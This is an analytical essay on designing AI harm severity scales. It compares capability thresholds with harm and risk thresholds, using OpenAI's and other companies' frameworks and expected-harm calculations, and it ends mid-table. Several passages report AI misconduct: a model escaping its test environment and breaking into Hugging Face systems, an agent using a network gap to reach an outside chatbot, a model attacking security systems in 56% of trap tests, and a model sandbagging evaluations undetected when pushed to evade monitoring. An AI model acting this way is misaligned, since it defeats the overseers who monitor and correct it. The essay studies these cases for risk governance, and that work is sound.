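# Can AI harm severity scales be defined without reference to specific capabilities?

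## What a severity scale measures, and where capability can enter it

A severity scale is an ordered set of levels for how bad a harm is. Doctors use such scales to grade injuries, seismologists use them to grade the effects of earthquakes, and researchers who collect accidents and abuses involving artificial intelligence now use them too. Most of these scales use things people can count afterwards, such as deaths or money lost. But many safety frameworks from AI companies concentrate on what a model can do, such as whether it could help somebody make a biological weapon, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026).

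A capability threshold is set at a particular ability, while a harm threshold is set at an amount of harm, such as 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The two don't always coincide, because a very capable model may never hurt anyone and a crude one may kill people. The question is whether a severity scale for AI harm can work with harm thresholds alone, without mentioning any particular ability.

A frontier model is one at or near the limit of what AI models can currently do. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) does not define the frontier by a fixed amount of training computation, so its boundary moves with the technology. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI that can plan towards a goal and carry out multi-step tasks in its environment with little or no human oversight. An affordance is a way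 to act that a system's surroundings give it, such as an internet connection or a bank account. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) lists capability and affordance separately in its hazard taxonomy. The distinction matters because an agent that understands payments perfectly still cannot lose anyone's money without access to an account.

### Severity, likelihood, risk and hazard

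Severity is how bad a harm is if it happens, and likelihood is the chance that it happens. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many product-safety standards, defines risk as a combination of "the probability of occurrence of harm" and "the severity of that harm", and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) follows safety engineering in defining a hazard as a potential source of harm. High voltage, for example, is a hazard even when nobody is near the cable.

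*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a report for the OECD, gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if the plant is in a densely populated area. The chemistry is the same in either place, and only the number of people nearby differs.

A common way to combine severity and likelihood is to calculate expected harm by multiplying the size of each possible harm by its probability and adding up the results. A one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths both come to ten expected deaths. The two prospects are far apart on a severity scale but equivalent under a risk threshold of ten expected deaths.

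*Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) shows that likelihood also depends on what counts as the event. Suppose a chatbot does harm in one conversation out of a million and holds ten million conversations a year. The probability of harm in any one conversation is tiny, but the probability of at least one harmful conversation during the year is above 99.99%, and the expected number is ten. Severity also depends on what counts as the event, though people notice this less often. Those ten harms could be counted as ten small events or one larger one. Perset and Aranda allow for the second reading, since their definition of an incident includes a "series of events" and small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. Anyone who writes a severity scale therefore has to define what one event is before the levels mean anything.

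Severity can also refer to either the harm an event did (realised severity) or the harm it could plausibly have done (potential severity). Perset and Aranda base their whole classification on this distinction. They define an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, and an AI hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident. This extends the engineers' term "hazard" to near misses, which did little or no harm but could have done much more. The AI Incident Database covers any "alleged harm or near harm event", according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), so the same near miss is a hazard under the OECD's definitions and an incident in the database.

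An assessor can often grade realised severity without knowing anything about the AI system, by counting the injured and adding up the financial costs. Grading potential severity requires judging what might have happened next, and it is hard to see how anyone could do that without some idea of what the system was able to do.

### Ranks and quantities

*On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (Stevens, 1946) classifies scales by how their numbers can be changed without making the scale less useful. An ordinal scale, such as the scale of mineral hardness, records only order, so any relabelling that keeps the order is harmless. A ratio scale has a true zero and equal units, so 200 represents twice as much as 100, and the only harmless change is multiplication by a constant, as in converting feet to inches. Counting is the most basic ratio scale, and deaths and dollars are both measured on ratio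 scales.

Most severity scales are ordinal, but people still add up their levels. Suppose a regulator grades AI accidents by financial loss. Level 1 covers losses under $10,000, and levels 2 to 5 start at $10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion. Company A has four level 2 accidents costing $100,000 each. Company B has one level 5 accident costing $20 billion. Adding the levels gives A a score of 8 and B a score of 5, so A looks worse, even though A's total loss is $400,000, one fifty-thousandth of B's. The result also depends on how the regulator numbers the levels. It could have numbered them 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 without changing their order, and then A would score 40 and B 10,000.

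Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often leads to fruitful results, and attributed the error to unequal steps between ranks. The steps may be nearly equal on a psychological test, but they are very unequal on a harm scale where each step is a hundredfold increase. The same weakness affects risk matrices, the tables that turn a frequency rating and a severity rating into a priority. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found little research that rigorously tests whether they improve decisions, and *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) argues for using ratio scales and probability distributions instead.

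The numbers for a ratio scale are hard to get. Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, point out that numerical severity scores in AI incident collections are often missing or inconsistent between sources. They favour ordinal labels in those cases because a ranking doesn't assume how far apart the levels are. That seems right for a harm like a violation of civil rights, which has no natural unit. Ratio scales also let us add deaths to deaths or dollars to dollars, but combining deaths with dollars requires somebody to choose an exchange rate.

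### Magnitude, intensity and saturation

Seismologists use two kinds of scale, which are a decent model for capability and harm. Magnitude measures an earthquake at its source, so each earthquake has one magnitude. *Earthquake Magnitude, Energy Release, and Shaking Intensity*, from the US Geological Survey (USGS), explains how to calculate the modern version, moment magnitude. The seismic moment *M*₀ is the rigidity of the rock times the area of fault that slipped times the distance it slipped. The magnitude is ⅔ (log₁₀ *M*₀ − 9.1). Each whole step up means about 32 times as much energy.

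Intensity measures the shaking at a particular place, traditionally from what people felt and what broke, so one earthquake has many intensities. The Northridge earthquake in California had a magnitude of 6.7 and the Nisqually earthquake in Washington State 6.8, but Northridge shook the ground harder and over a wider area because it was shallower, at 3 to 11 miles down compared with more than 30. A model's capability is roughly like magnitude, although no single number captures it. The harm is like intensity because it depends on who and what is exposed.

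Even a scale of effects can depend on technology. Earthquake intensity scales rate effects on buildings, and buildings change. The Mercalli-Cancani-Sieberg scale, which Italian researchers mostly used until 2009, does not account for reinforced concrete, because there was almost none when August Sieberg compiled the scale between 1912 and 1932. According to *EMS-98 (European Macroseismic Scale)*, a page by the German geosciences centre GFZ, the group that developed its European successor had to add new building types, including earthquake-resistant ones, without making a century of older ratings useless. In theory, ratings on the old scale should now be too low for modern towns, by as much as a full degree in places rebuilt after an earthquake. Vannucci, Lolli and Gasperini (2024), in *A theoretical comparison among macroseismic scales used in Italy*, report that actual ratings differ slightly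 in the opposite direction, by about 0.06 of a degree on average. They suspect, among other things, that investigators misjudge how vulnerable the buildings are. If so, the people applying the scale introduced at least as much distortion as its outdated wording did.

A scale saturates when it cannot distinguish between events above its top level. This happened with Japan's quick earthquake magnitude scale on 11 March 2011. The Japan Meteorological Agency's *Lessons learned from the tsunami disaster* (2013) explains that the scale relies on seismic waves with periods of up to about five seconds. Those waves hardly get any larger above magnitude 8 or so, which gives the scale an unintended ceiling. The first estimate that afternoon was 7.9, but the true figure was 9.0, or about 45 times the energy by the USGS's ratio. The agency forecast a three-metre tsunami for Iwate Prefecture, and surveyors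 later found traces up to 16 metres high at Ofunato, on that coast. The agency accepts that the low forecasts may have led some people to trust the seawalls and leave late.

Adding levels to the scale would not have helped, because the waves it measured no longer showed how large an earthquake was. Moment magnitude works for earthquakes of all sizes, as USGS's *Moment magnitude, Richter scale* notes, because it is based on a different physical quantity.

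AI harm scales can saturate in the ordinary way, by running out of levels. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a five-level scale whose top level begins at a million deaths and extends to threats to humanity's existence. The same level covers financial losses from $100 billion to over $10 trillion, so two disasters whose costs differ a hundredfold could both score 5. A count of deaths or dollars has no top level, which is another argument for using ratio units where they exist.

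### Three places where capability can enter

The unit of harm is whatever the scale counts. A scale might place a model at level 3 if it can find an unknown security flaw unaided, and at level 4 if it can combine ten such flaws into one attack. These levels are defined entirely by abilities, and a model could reach either without harming anyone. Something close to this happens in practice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model is unable to pursue hidden goals. The reviewers found no formal definition of "severe harm" in that argument, only the examples "persuasion, self-proliferation, and cyberoffense", which are all things a model does. They would have expected a medical safety case to use patient outcomes and a car maker's to use an injury scale.

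A scope condition is a rule about which events a severity scale applies to. Suppose a law requires a report whenever ten or more people die and the software involved ran on a model able to write working malware. Two hospitals each lose twelve patients to faulty dosing software, which runs on a frontier model at one hospital and a simple lookup table at the other. The harm is equally severe, but only the first hospital's deaths enter the register of reported events. Removing the condition would add events to the register without changing the severity level of any already in it. Keeping it makes comparisons between years misleading, because the register grows as ordinary models become able to write malware, even if hospitals become no more dangerous.

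The assignment rule is the evidence and procedure used to give an event or a model its level. Suppose an agent with access to a company's bank account pays $2,000 to the wrong supplier, and the bank returns the money the same day. The scale counts dollars and covers all software, so neither its unit nor its scope refers to capability. An assessor grading realised severity gives the event the lowest level. An assessor grading potential severity has to estimate how much could have been lost. The account held $40 million and had no transfer limit, and the agent could have made hundreds of payments before anyone checked. The unit is still dollars, but the level now depends on the agent's abilities and affordances.

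Some rules for assigning severity levels don't count losses. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (2026) grades attacks on AI agents from L0 to L6 by the kind of action the agent took. An irreversible action that affects only the current user is L3, while an action that gains the agent new privileges, such as an access token, is L5. An agent that permanently wipes out its user's savings would therefore rank below one that obtains a token and never uses it. This ranking is a reasonable guide to how much worse things could have become, though it is an odd record of damage.

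We therefore need to ask separately whether a severity scale's unit, scope condition and assignment rule can do without capabilities, since a scale may avoid them in one and depend heavily on them in another. We examine each of the nine cases below, from company frameworks to software security, on all three.

### Why leave capabilities out, and why keep them in

The best reason to leave specific capabilities out of a severity scale is that the scale can then remain useful as the technology changes. A level defined by an ability becomes outdated once every model has that ability, and it misses dangers from abilities nobody thought to list. Deaths and dollars do not become outdated in this way, at least if the units still apply when agents gain new ways to act. They also allow comparison across technologies. A government deciding between AI safety and dam safety can compare deaths from each,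 but it cannot make a similar comparison using a score for malware writing.

However, people can count harm only after it happens. Japan bases its tsunami warnings on an earthquake's magnitude, which measures the source, because magnitude is available within three minutes and the waves may be only minutes away. A measure of effects would be more relevant but would come too late. Tests of what a model can do are also available before harm occurs, and this advantage may be decisive when the harm can't be reversed. But early measures can be wrong, and Japan's error was largest for the earthquake that mattered most, the one in 2011 that it first estimated at magnitude 7.9.

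*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, from the research centre GovAI, proposes that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then make decisions mainly by the capability thresholds. A risk threshold might be that an AI system must not raise the probability of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. GovAI considers risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably. This plan defines the limit in terms of harm and uses capabilities to judge whether a system is within it, which works only if somebody can estimate how much harm a given capability is likely to cause.

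## Company safety frameworks: one statement of harm, levels set by capability

AI companies already do something close to what GovAI proposes, but they mostly leave out the step that connects a capability to an amount of harm. OpenAI is the most useful example because it puts numbers on severe harm and has described in some detail how it rated one model.

### OpenAI's definition of severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is its policy for deciding which abilities in its models are dangerous and what protection they require. In September 2026, OpenAI was still using the wording from 15 April 2025. A footnote on the first page defines severe harm as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people" or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI chose this high threshold so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with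 smaller harms elsewhere.

This harm threshold mentions no capability. But it has only one level, so it does not separate 3,000 deaths from 3 million. OpenAI uses it to help decide which abilities to track. According to *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The harm must be plausible, severe, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI must be able to measure the ability. The risk must also be "net new", which roughly means that the same people could not have done the same damage at the same cost with the tools of 2021.

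Most of this scope condition doesn't concern the amount of harm. Suppose a criminal gang uses a chatbot to attack hospital computers and 3,000 patients die, but the gang could have done the same thing for the same money in 2021. The death toll is well above OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, but the risk isn't net new. Nuclear weapons are an even clearer example. A nuclear explosion in a city would easily count as severe harm, but in 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of "Research Categories", which it studies without fully tracking. It cited physical barriers, such as the need to obtain fissile material, and said that weapons development can't be fully studied outside classified settings. OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework altogether because it decided that the risks of persuasion did not fit the definition of severe harm.

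### What High and Critical rank

OpenAI tracks three areas and gives each two levels. A model is High if its abilities significantly increase the risk of severe harm through existing routes, and Critical if they open a new route with no ready precedent. A High model needs safeguards before release, while a Critical one needs them during development too. Earlier versions of the framework also had low and medium levels, but OpenAI removed them because they played no part in its decisions.

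| Area | High: the model can | Critical: the model can | Harm OpenAI associates with the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | help a novice make a known biological or chemical threat | help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a biological one from start to finish without people | High: more frequent terror attacks. Critical: possibly millions of deaths |
| Cybersecurity | automate attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automate the discovery and use of valuable software flaws | find and use unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems unaided, or invent and run new kinds of attack | High: a greater volume of attacks. Critical: catastrophe caused by a single actor |
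| AI self-improvement | help OpenAI's researchers as much as a strong mid-career engineer assisting each of them would | automate AI research fully, for example by producing a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | High: research starts to accelerate. Critical: human oversight cannot keep up |

Only one of the six levels includes a number of deaths, and none includes a sum of money. In biology, severity does seem to rise between High and Critical, from more frequent attacks with known agents to a possible death toll in the millions. The harm from AI self-improvement is indirect, because faster research could produce other dangerous abilities before anyone is ready for them. OpenAI doesn't try to estimate how many people this might hurt.

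High and Critical differ mainly in novelty, which isn't the same as severity. A novice who releases a known pathogen could kill more people than an expert who develops a new one but doesn't release it. In biology, High also partly reflects likelihood, since the associated risk is that attacks become more common. The two levels therefore combine the severity of the harm, its probability and the novelty of the route to it, and an outsider can't separate these from the label alone.

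### Astra, from definition to safeguard

We can follow the whole process in cybersecurity, because OpenAI rated a model Critical in that area for the first time in 2026. A zero-day exploit is a working method of using a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about. The Critical level covers zero-day exploits "of all severity levels", but severity there presumably refers to grades of software flaw, not to harm to people.

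OpenAI warned on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was Critical. It published the evidence on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which a model writes exploits for known flaws. Because Astra's training data might have included those flaws, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better on this version than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

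Human experts also led tests against a well-protected browser and operating system. Astra built an attack that ran commands on the underlying computer as soon as the browser opened a particular file. It also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. It therefore assigns a level by testing abilities and judging whether the combined results meet the level's definition. Some judgement was unavoidable because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and no test covers that many.

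The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, restarting it on 28 August, while some smaller-scale work continued. It had also trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, restricted its most advanced cyber abilities to selected testers and added monitors that can interrupt it. In tests where people tried to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also set traps to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to do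 so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did.

OpenAI decided that these safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and released the model on 3 September. The test results are good evidence about what Astra can do and how it behaves, but none of them measures harm. To judge whether a browser exploit could cause thousands of deaths, someone has to estimate which systems attackers would choose, how many people depend on them and how quickly engineers could restore them. A refusal rate doesn't measure harm either, because the requests that get past the model's own refusals might come from bored students or from a hostile government, and other safeguards might stop them anyway. OpenAI's posts about Astra contain no estimate of harm in lives or money.

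Capability was also a poor guide to actual harm that summer. In July an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI had rated Sol High. The incident doesn't make the ratings wrong, because they are meant to describe the harm a model could cause, not the harm it has caused.

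### A much lower harm line with the same levels

OpenAI wrote a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), to satisfy frontier AI laws, including those of California and the EU. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. These thresholds are at least 40 times lower for people and 200 times lower for money than those in the first framework, where "thousands" of people must mean at least 2,000 and "hundreds of billions" of dollars at least $200 billion.

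The capability levels hardly changed. The newer framework has three tiers, and in both cybersecurity and biology its Tier 3 repeats the wording of Critical almost exactly. Tier 2 is very close to High. If OpenAI had derived its levels from the amount of harm, a change this large should have shifted them, or at least added a level for a model that could help kill 50 people but not 2,000. Tier 1 is new, but it describes help that is mostly available from public sources or that gives experts a small advantage.

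OpenAI's experts probably decided which abilities seemed alarming and attached them to whichever definition of harm applied. OpenAI could reply that the same description works for both definitions because a model able to break into many critical systems exceeds both harm thresholds. That is plausible for the top tier but less convincing for lower tiers, where a fortyfold difference in deaths should matter. The new framework mentions estimating the severity and probability of harm, but it does this "where appropriate and practicable" by using the tiers, which describe abilities.

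The list of risks did change. The newer framework includes manipulation, such as interference in elections, although persuasion had been removed from the older one. OpenAI has no settled tiers for manipulation yet and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The frameworks also imply different dollar values for a life, if the casualty and financial thresholds in each definition are meant to be equally bad. At the lowest figures, the older definition equates one death or grave injury with $100 million, and the newer one equates a death with $20 million. OpenAI presents neither figure as a valuation, and both may well be accidental.

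### Levels that depend on access

Critical is OpenAI's top level, so a model far more capable than Astra would also be Critical, and in this sense the scale has begun to saturate in cybersecurity. The test has too, since no model can score above 100% on ExploitBench. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to better reflect future models and the environments they operate in. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) linked the revision to models approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dates back to 2023. The abilities OpenAI had placed at the top of the scale were reached in less than three years.

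OpenAI has since paid more attention to a model's surroundings in two documents. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run of the kind OpenAI had paused. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff and release to the public. The divisions between these stages depend largely on who can use the model and what it can reach, which makes them closer to affordances than to amounts of harm or abilities.

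日本時事新聞 reports that a model in the research stage works in an isolated environment, while a model in staff use can reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI considers the move from research to staff use a major change in danger, even though the model may be no more capable the day after the move than the day before. A level based only on capability would not reflect this change, and neither would a count of realised harm, at least until something went wrong.

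OpenAI also investigates failed safeguards whether or not they cause harm. On 20 September, an agent in training found a gap in the network settings and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing it three minutes later, and the company stopped the task after two and a half hours. It then suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. On a scale of deaths or dollars, the event would probably score close to zero, apart from the cost of the delay. OpenAI was responding to potential severity, which depended on what the agent might have done with a better connection.

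### Google DeepMind and Anthropic

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes more about harm in the levels themselves. A model reaches the cyber level if it gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". This definition is worded like a risk threshold and doesn't depend on a particular hacking technique.

However, Google DeepMind has not specified where severe harm begins. Suppose a model adds a 1% chance of an attack that costs $50 billion, which is $500 million in added expected harm. The model has reached the level if severe harm starts at $100 million, but not if it starts at $1 billion. Two careful assessors could therefore agree on every fact and still disagree about the result. In practice, they would have to judge by whether the model's hacking ability seemed serious. The outside reviewers of Google DeepMind's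 scheming safety case found the same gap in that case.

Another weakness of defining a policy by a list of abilities is that when an ability is taken off the list, the policy no longer covers the harms that would have come through it. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy named cyber operations as an area of concern without settling which ability would cross a line, and version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic can still test its models for hacking and guard against it in other ways. But a line drawn at 1,000 deaths would cover a cyberattack that killed 1,000 people even without a cyber category.

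### Why companies prefer capability thresholds

*Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop frontier models, compares several ways to set a limit. Compute thresholds are based on the amount of computation used to train a model. They are easy to check, but a small model may be dangerous and a large one harmless, so the Forum would use them at most as a first filter. The paper also covers risk thresholds and capability thresholds, which GovAI would combine. The Forum's example of an unacceptable capability is giving clear instructions for making a highly lethal and contagious pathogen. Outcome-based thresholds start with an intolerable outcome and depend on whether a model could help bring it about.

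The Forum accepts that risk thresholds have the most direct link to effects on society. Aviation regulators use them, for instance by limiting the probability of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. But those regulators have records of past flights and understand how aircraft fail. AI developers have little history, they expect kinds of failure that nobody has seen before, and the harm depends on how millions of people use a model. The Forum concludes that capability thresholds, the most common type, are a reasonable compromise because capabilities are easier to measure than risk and more closely linked to danger than computation is.

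The other reason is timing, as it is for Japan's tsunami warnings. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework notes that the company may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. Without its references to capability, the framework would still define severe harm but would give no way to apply that definition to a new model. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that company policies share a commitment to halt development if "capabilities of concern" emerge before the company has protections in place.

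This is a strong argument for using capabilities as evidence but a weaker one for leaving out the harm estimate. Capability measurements are also less reliable than the Forum's comparison suggests. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, since users may later find ways to get more out of it. A model may also hide its abilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when testers pushed it to evade monitoring, could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. OpenAI found that Astra generally respected safety restrictions more than its predecessor did, so this result doesn't show that Astra usually hides its abilities. Still, capability thresholds depend on models showing their abilities when tested.

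Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, examined how far companies specify harm in their safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, they scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields like aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, which means that much of the shortfall is not due to missing science.

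They define risk tolerance as the maximum risk a company will accept, expressed as both a probability and a severity. Every company scored below 25% on this. Many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached. OpenAI's definition of severe harm is better because it contains numbers, but it gives only the severity and no probability. A complete tolerance might be that OpenAI's models must not add more than a one-in-10,000 chance per year of an event that kills 2,000 people.

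These scores call for some caution because Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written rather than what they did, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved subjective judgement. Siméon Campos, one of the assessors, was also lead author of the risk management scheme they used as a benchmark. The study came out in December 2025, before Anthropic's version 3.0 and OpenAI's second framework. The low marks on risk tolerance are still easy to believe, given how little the companies claim to have done on it.

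The Forum and SaferAI disagree less than it might seem. A company can state how much risk it would accept even if it can't estimate its actual risk very well, just as a city can set a limit for air pollution before it has good sensors. Stelling and colleagues argue that a written tolerance would let outsiders see when a company weakened its standards. That benefit doesn't require precise estimates. They would matter if the tolerance alone determined whether a company could release a model, and nobody seems close to having them.

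### Starting from outcomes

Outcome-based thresholds seem the most promising way to write a company framework that doesn't refer to capabilities. The Forum's example is Meta's February 2025 framework. The developer starts with outcomes it considers intolerable, then writes threat scenarios of how somebody could misuse a model to produce them. Assessors test whether the model "could uniquely enable" one of the scenarios.

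Suppose the harm threshold is a winter power cut that kills 5,000 people, an outcome that can be described without reference to AI. In the threat scenario, a small group is highly motivated to break into the computers that control the electricity grid but can't do it alone. Assessors therefore have to find out whether the model can do the break-in, probably using tests much like the ones OpenAI used on Astra. Whether the model has reached the threshold depends on its capabilities, even though the threshold itself is defined by an outcome.

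The word "uniquely" also makes a model's level depend on what other models can do. If only one model can manage the break-in, it meets the test. If a rival then releases an equally capable model, neither uniquely enables the attack, at least on a literal reading. The first model's level goes down even though the grid is no safer and attackers have more choice. OpenAI avoids this in biology by comparing its models with a fixed baseline, the tools available in 2021. It may still relax safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable ones, but only under conditions, including that this must not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warn that this could let the whole industry lower its standards.

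Starting from outcomes still helps when new abilities appear. A later model might be no better at hacking but able to imitate a senior engineer on the telephone and talk staff into shutting down substations. OpenAI's cyber level might not cover this, and persuasion is no longer in its Preparedness Framework. An outcome-based framework already lists the 5,000 deaths, so anyone who thinks of the telephone call can add it there as a scenario. But someone has to think of it, and most of the twelve companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already identified.

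## Turning capability thresholds into expected harm: a worked attempt

An outcome such as 5,000 deaths in a power cut can guide a decision about a particular AI model only if somebody estimates how much more likely the model makes that outcome. GovAI proposes deriving capability thresholds from such estimates in three steps. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces how an AI system's abilities could lead to harm. Finally, it uses the risk model to find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable limit, and sets the capability threshold there.

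GovAI favors risk thresholds partly because they make it easier to treat different dangers consistently. Capability thresholds chosen on their own may be strict about hacking and lax about persuasion, since the two abilities have no common unit, whereas expected deaths or dollars can cover both. Fixing a limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But a company that knows the limit has a reason to produce low estimates. Because the estimates are also unreliable, GovAI wants risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

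A risk threshold also needs a time period, a measure of AI's contribution, and a baseline, in addition to a number of deaths and a probability. Twelve months suits business planning, but a biological weapon may take several years to develop. GovAI would measure the absolute increase in risk that AI causes, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that if the baseline moves with each new model, it can hide a steady rise in total risk.

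### What experts want thresholds to measure

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), Schuett, Choi and colleagues at GovAI, Oxford and the OECD report how far 166 experts, surveyed in autumn 2024, agreed with statements about such thresholds, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). On average, the experts supported both capability thresholds (1.13) and risk thresholds (1.07), and they thought that different thresholds should use different measures.

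They were less enthusiastic about basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds, which averaged 0.54. People in the private sector were neutral, at −0.08, while everyone else averaged 0.70. Only about 25 respondents said they worked in the private sector, so I wouldn't read much into the exact gap. The experts agreed much more strongly that reliable methods of estimating risk are lacking (1.23) and that companies may play risks down (1.44). They therefore seem to doubt that anyone can estimate risk honestly and well. Jonas Schuett co-wrote both GovAI's proposal and the survey, and the survey had no question about whether thresholds were a good idea.

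In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds with a margin of safety. They recommend multiplying likelihood by impact, and grading impact on scales such as 0 to 10 deaths, then 11 to 100. But their thresholds for weapons and cyberattacks are not stated in deaths or dollars. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the threshold if it is "substantially more useful" to an attacker than sources such as the internet and technical manuals. They concede that giving novices this knowledge might be tolerable if almost none of them could act on it. Because they lack reliable estimates of how many could, they base the threshold on the knowledge the model provides.

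For economic disruption, however, Raman and colleagues include an outcome, large groups of people falling into poverty. Perhaps this is because governments already collect statistics on jobs and poverty, while nobody has any on AI-assisted nuclear attacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, gives "meaningful uplift" as another example of a phrase without a number.

### The formula, with invented numbers

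Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to supply the numbers. They wanted a minimum threshold that every company could share and outsiders could check. For cyberattacks and biological weapons they start from expected harm, which they calculate separately for each pathway, meaning each kind of attack by each kind of attacker:

expected harm per year = *N* × *P* × *h*

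Here *N* is the number of attempts in a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the average harm from a success. The harm due to AI is the result with AI minus the result without it, summed over all pathways. This total is then scaled by an exposure multiplier, *s*, for how widely the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 when the public can use the model through the company's servers, higher when anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards, and lower when only vetted customers have access.

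Suppose criminals try to extort money from dental clinics by locking their computers. They make 1,000 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $200,000, so the baseline harm is $20 million a year. After a company releases a new model to the public, there are 1,500 attempts a year and 12% succeed. The harm rises to 1,500 × 0.12 × $200,000, or $36 million, of which $16 million is due to the model. The added harm would be $32 million with a multiplier of 2 for a downloadable model, or $800,000 with a multiplier of 0.05 for vetted customers. If a regulator allowed $4 million of added harm, the company would have to cut exposure to a quarter of public access.

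In this example, AI has made the harm more frequent, but each attack does the same amount of damage as before. Anterola and colleagues make the same simplification in their main calculation, where *h* stays fixed and AI changes only the number of attempts and how often they succeed.

### Cybercrime: from $500 billion to 1.5%

Anterola and colleagues use an estimate by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion of harm a year worldwide, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate draws on surveys of British businesses and American individuals. It includes cybersecurity spending but leaves out stolen intellectual property and damage to reputations. Victims reported only $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a figure best treated as a lower bound.

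Anterola and colleagues divide the $500 billion among ten pathways, from mass phishing to attacks on a whole country. One pathway is ransomware against large companies, where 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and an average loss of $4 million produce $100 billion in harm. They assume that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released in April 2026, would add 5,000 attempts if the public could use it, and that 60% of these would succeed. The added harm would be 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.

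The 60% comes from a test in which a model tries to break into a simulated company network, a task with 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed all 32 in six of ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten, and none of the earlier models in the comparison completed the task.

Public access to a model like Mythos Preview adds $67.9 billion a year in harm across all ten pathways. The other estimates depend on how widely the company releases the model and which baseline is right.

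| Release | Exposure multiplier | Added harm, $100bn baseline | $500bn baseline | $1,000bn baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download it | 2 | $27.2bn | $135.8bn | $271.6bn |
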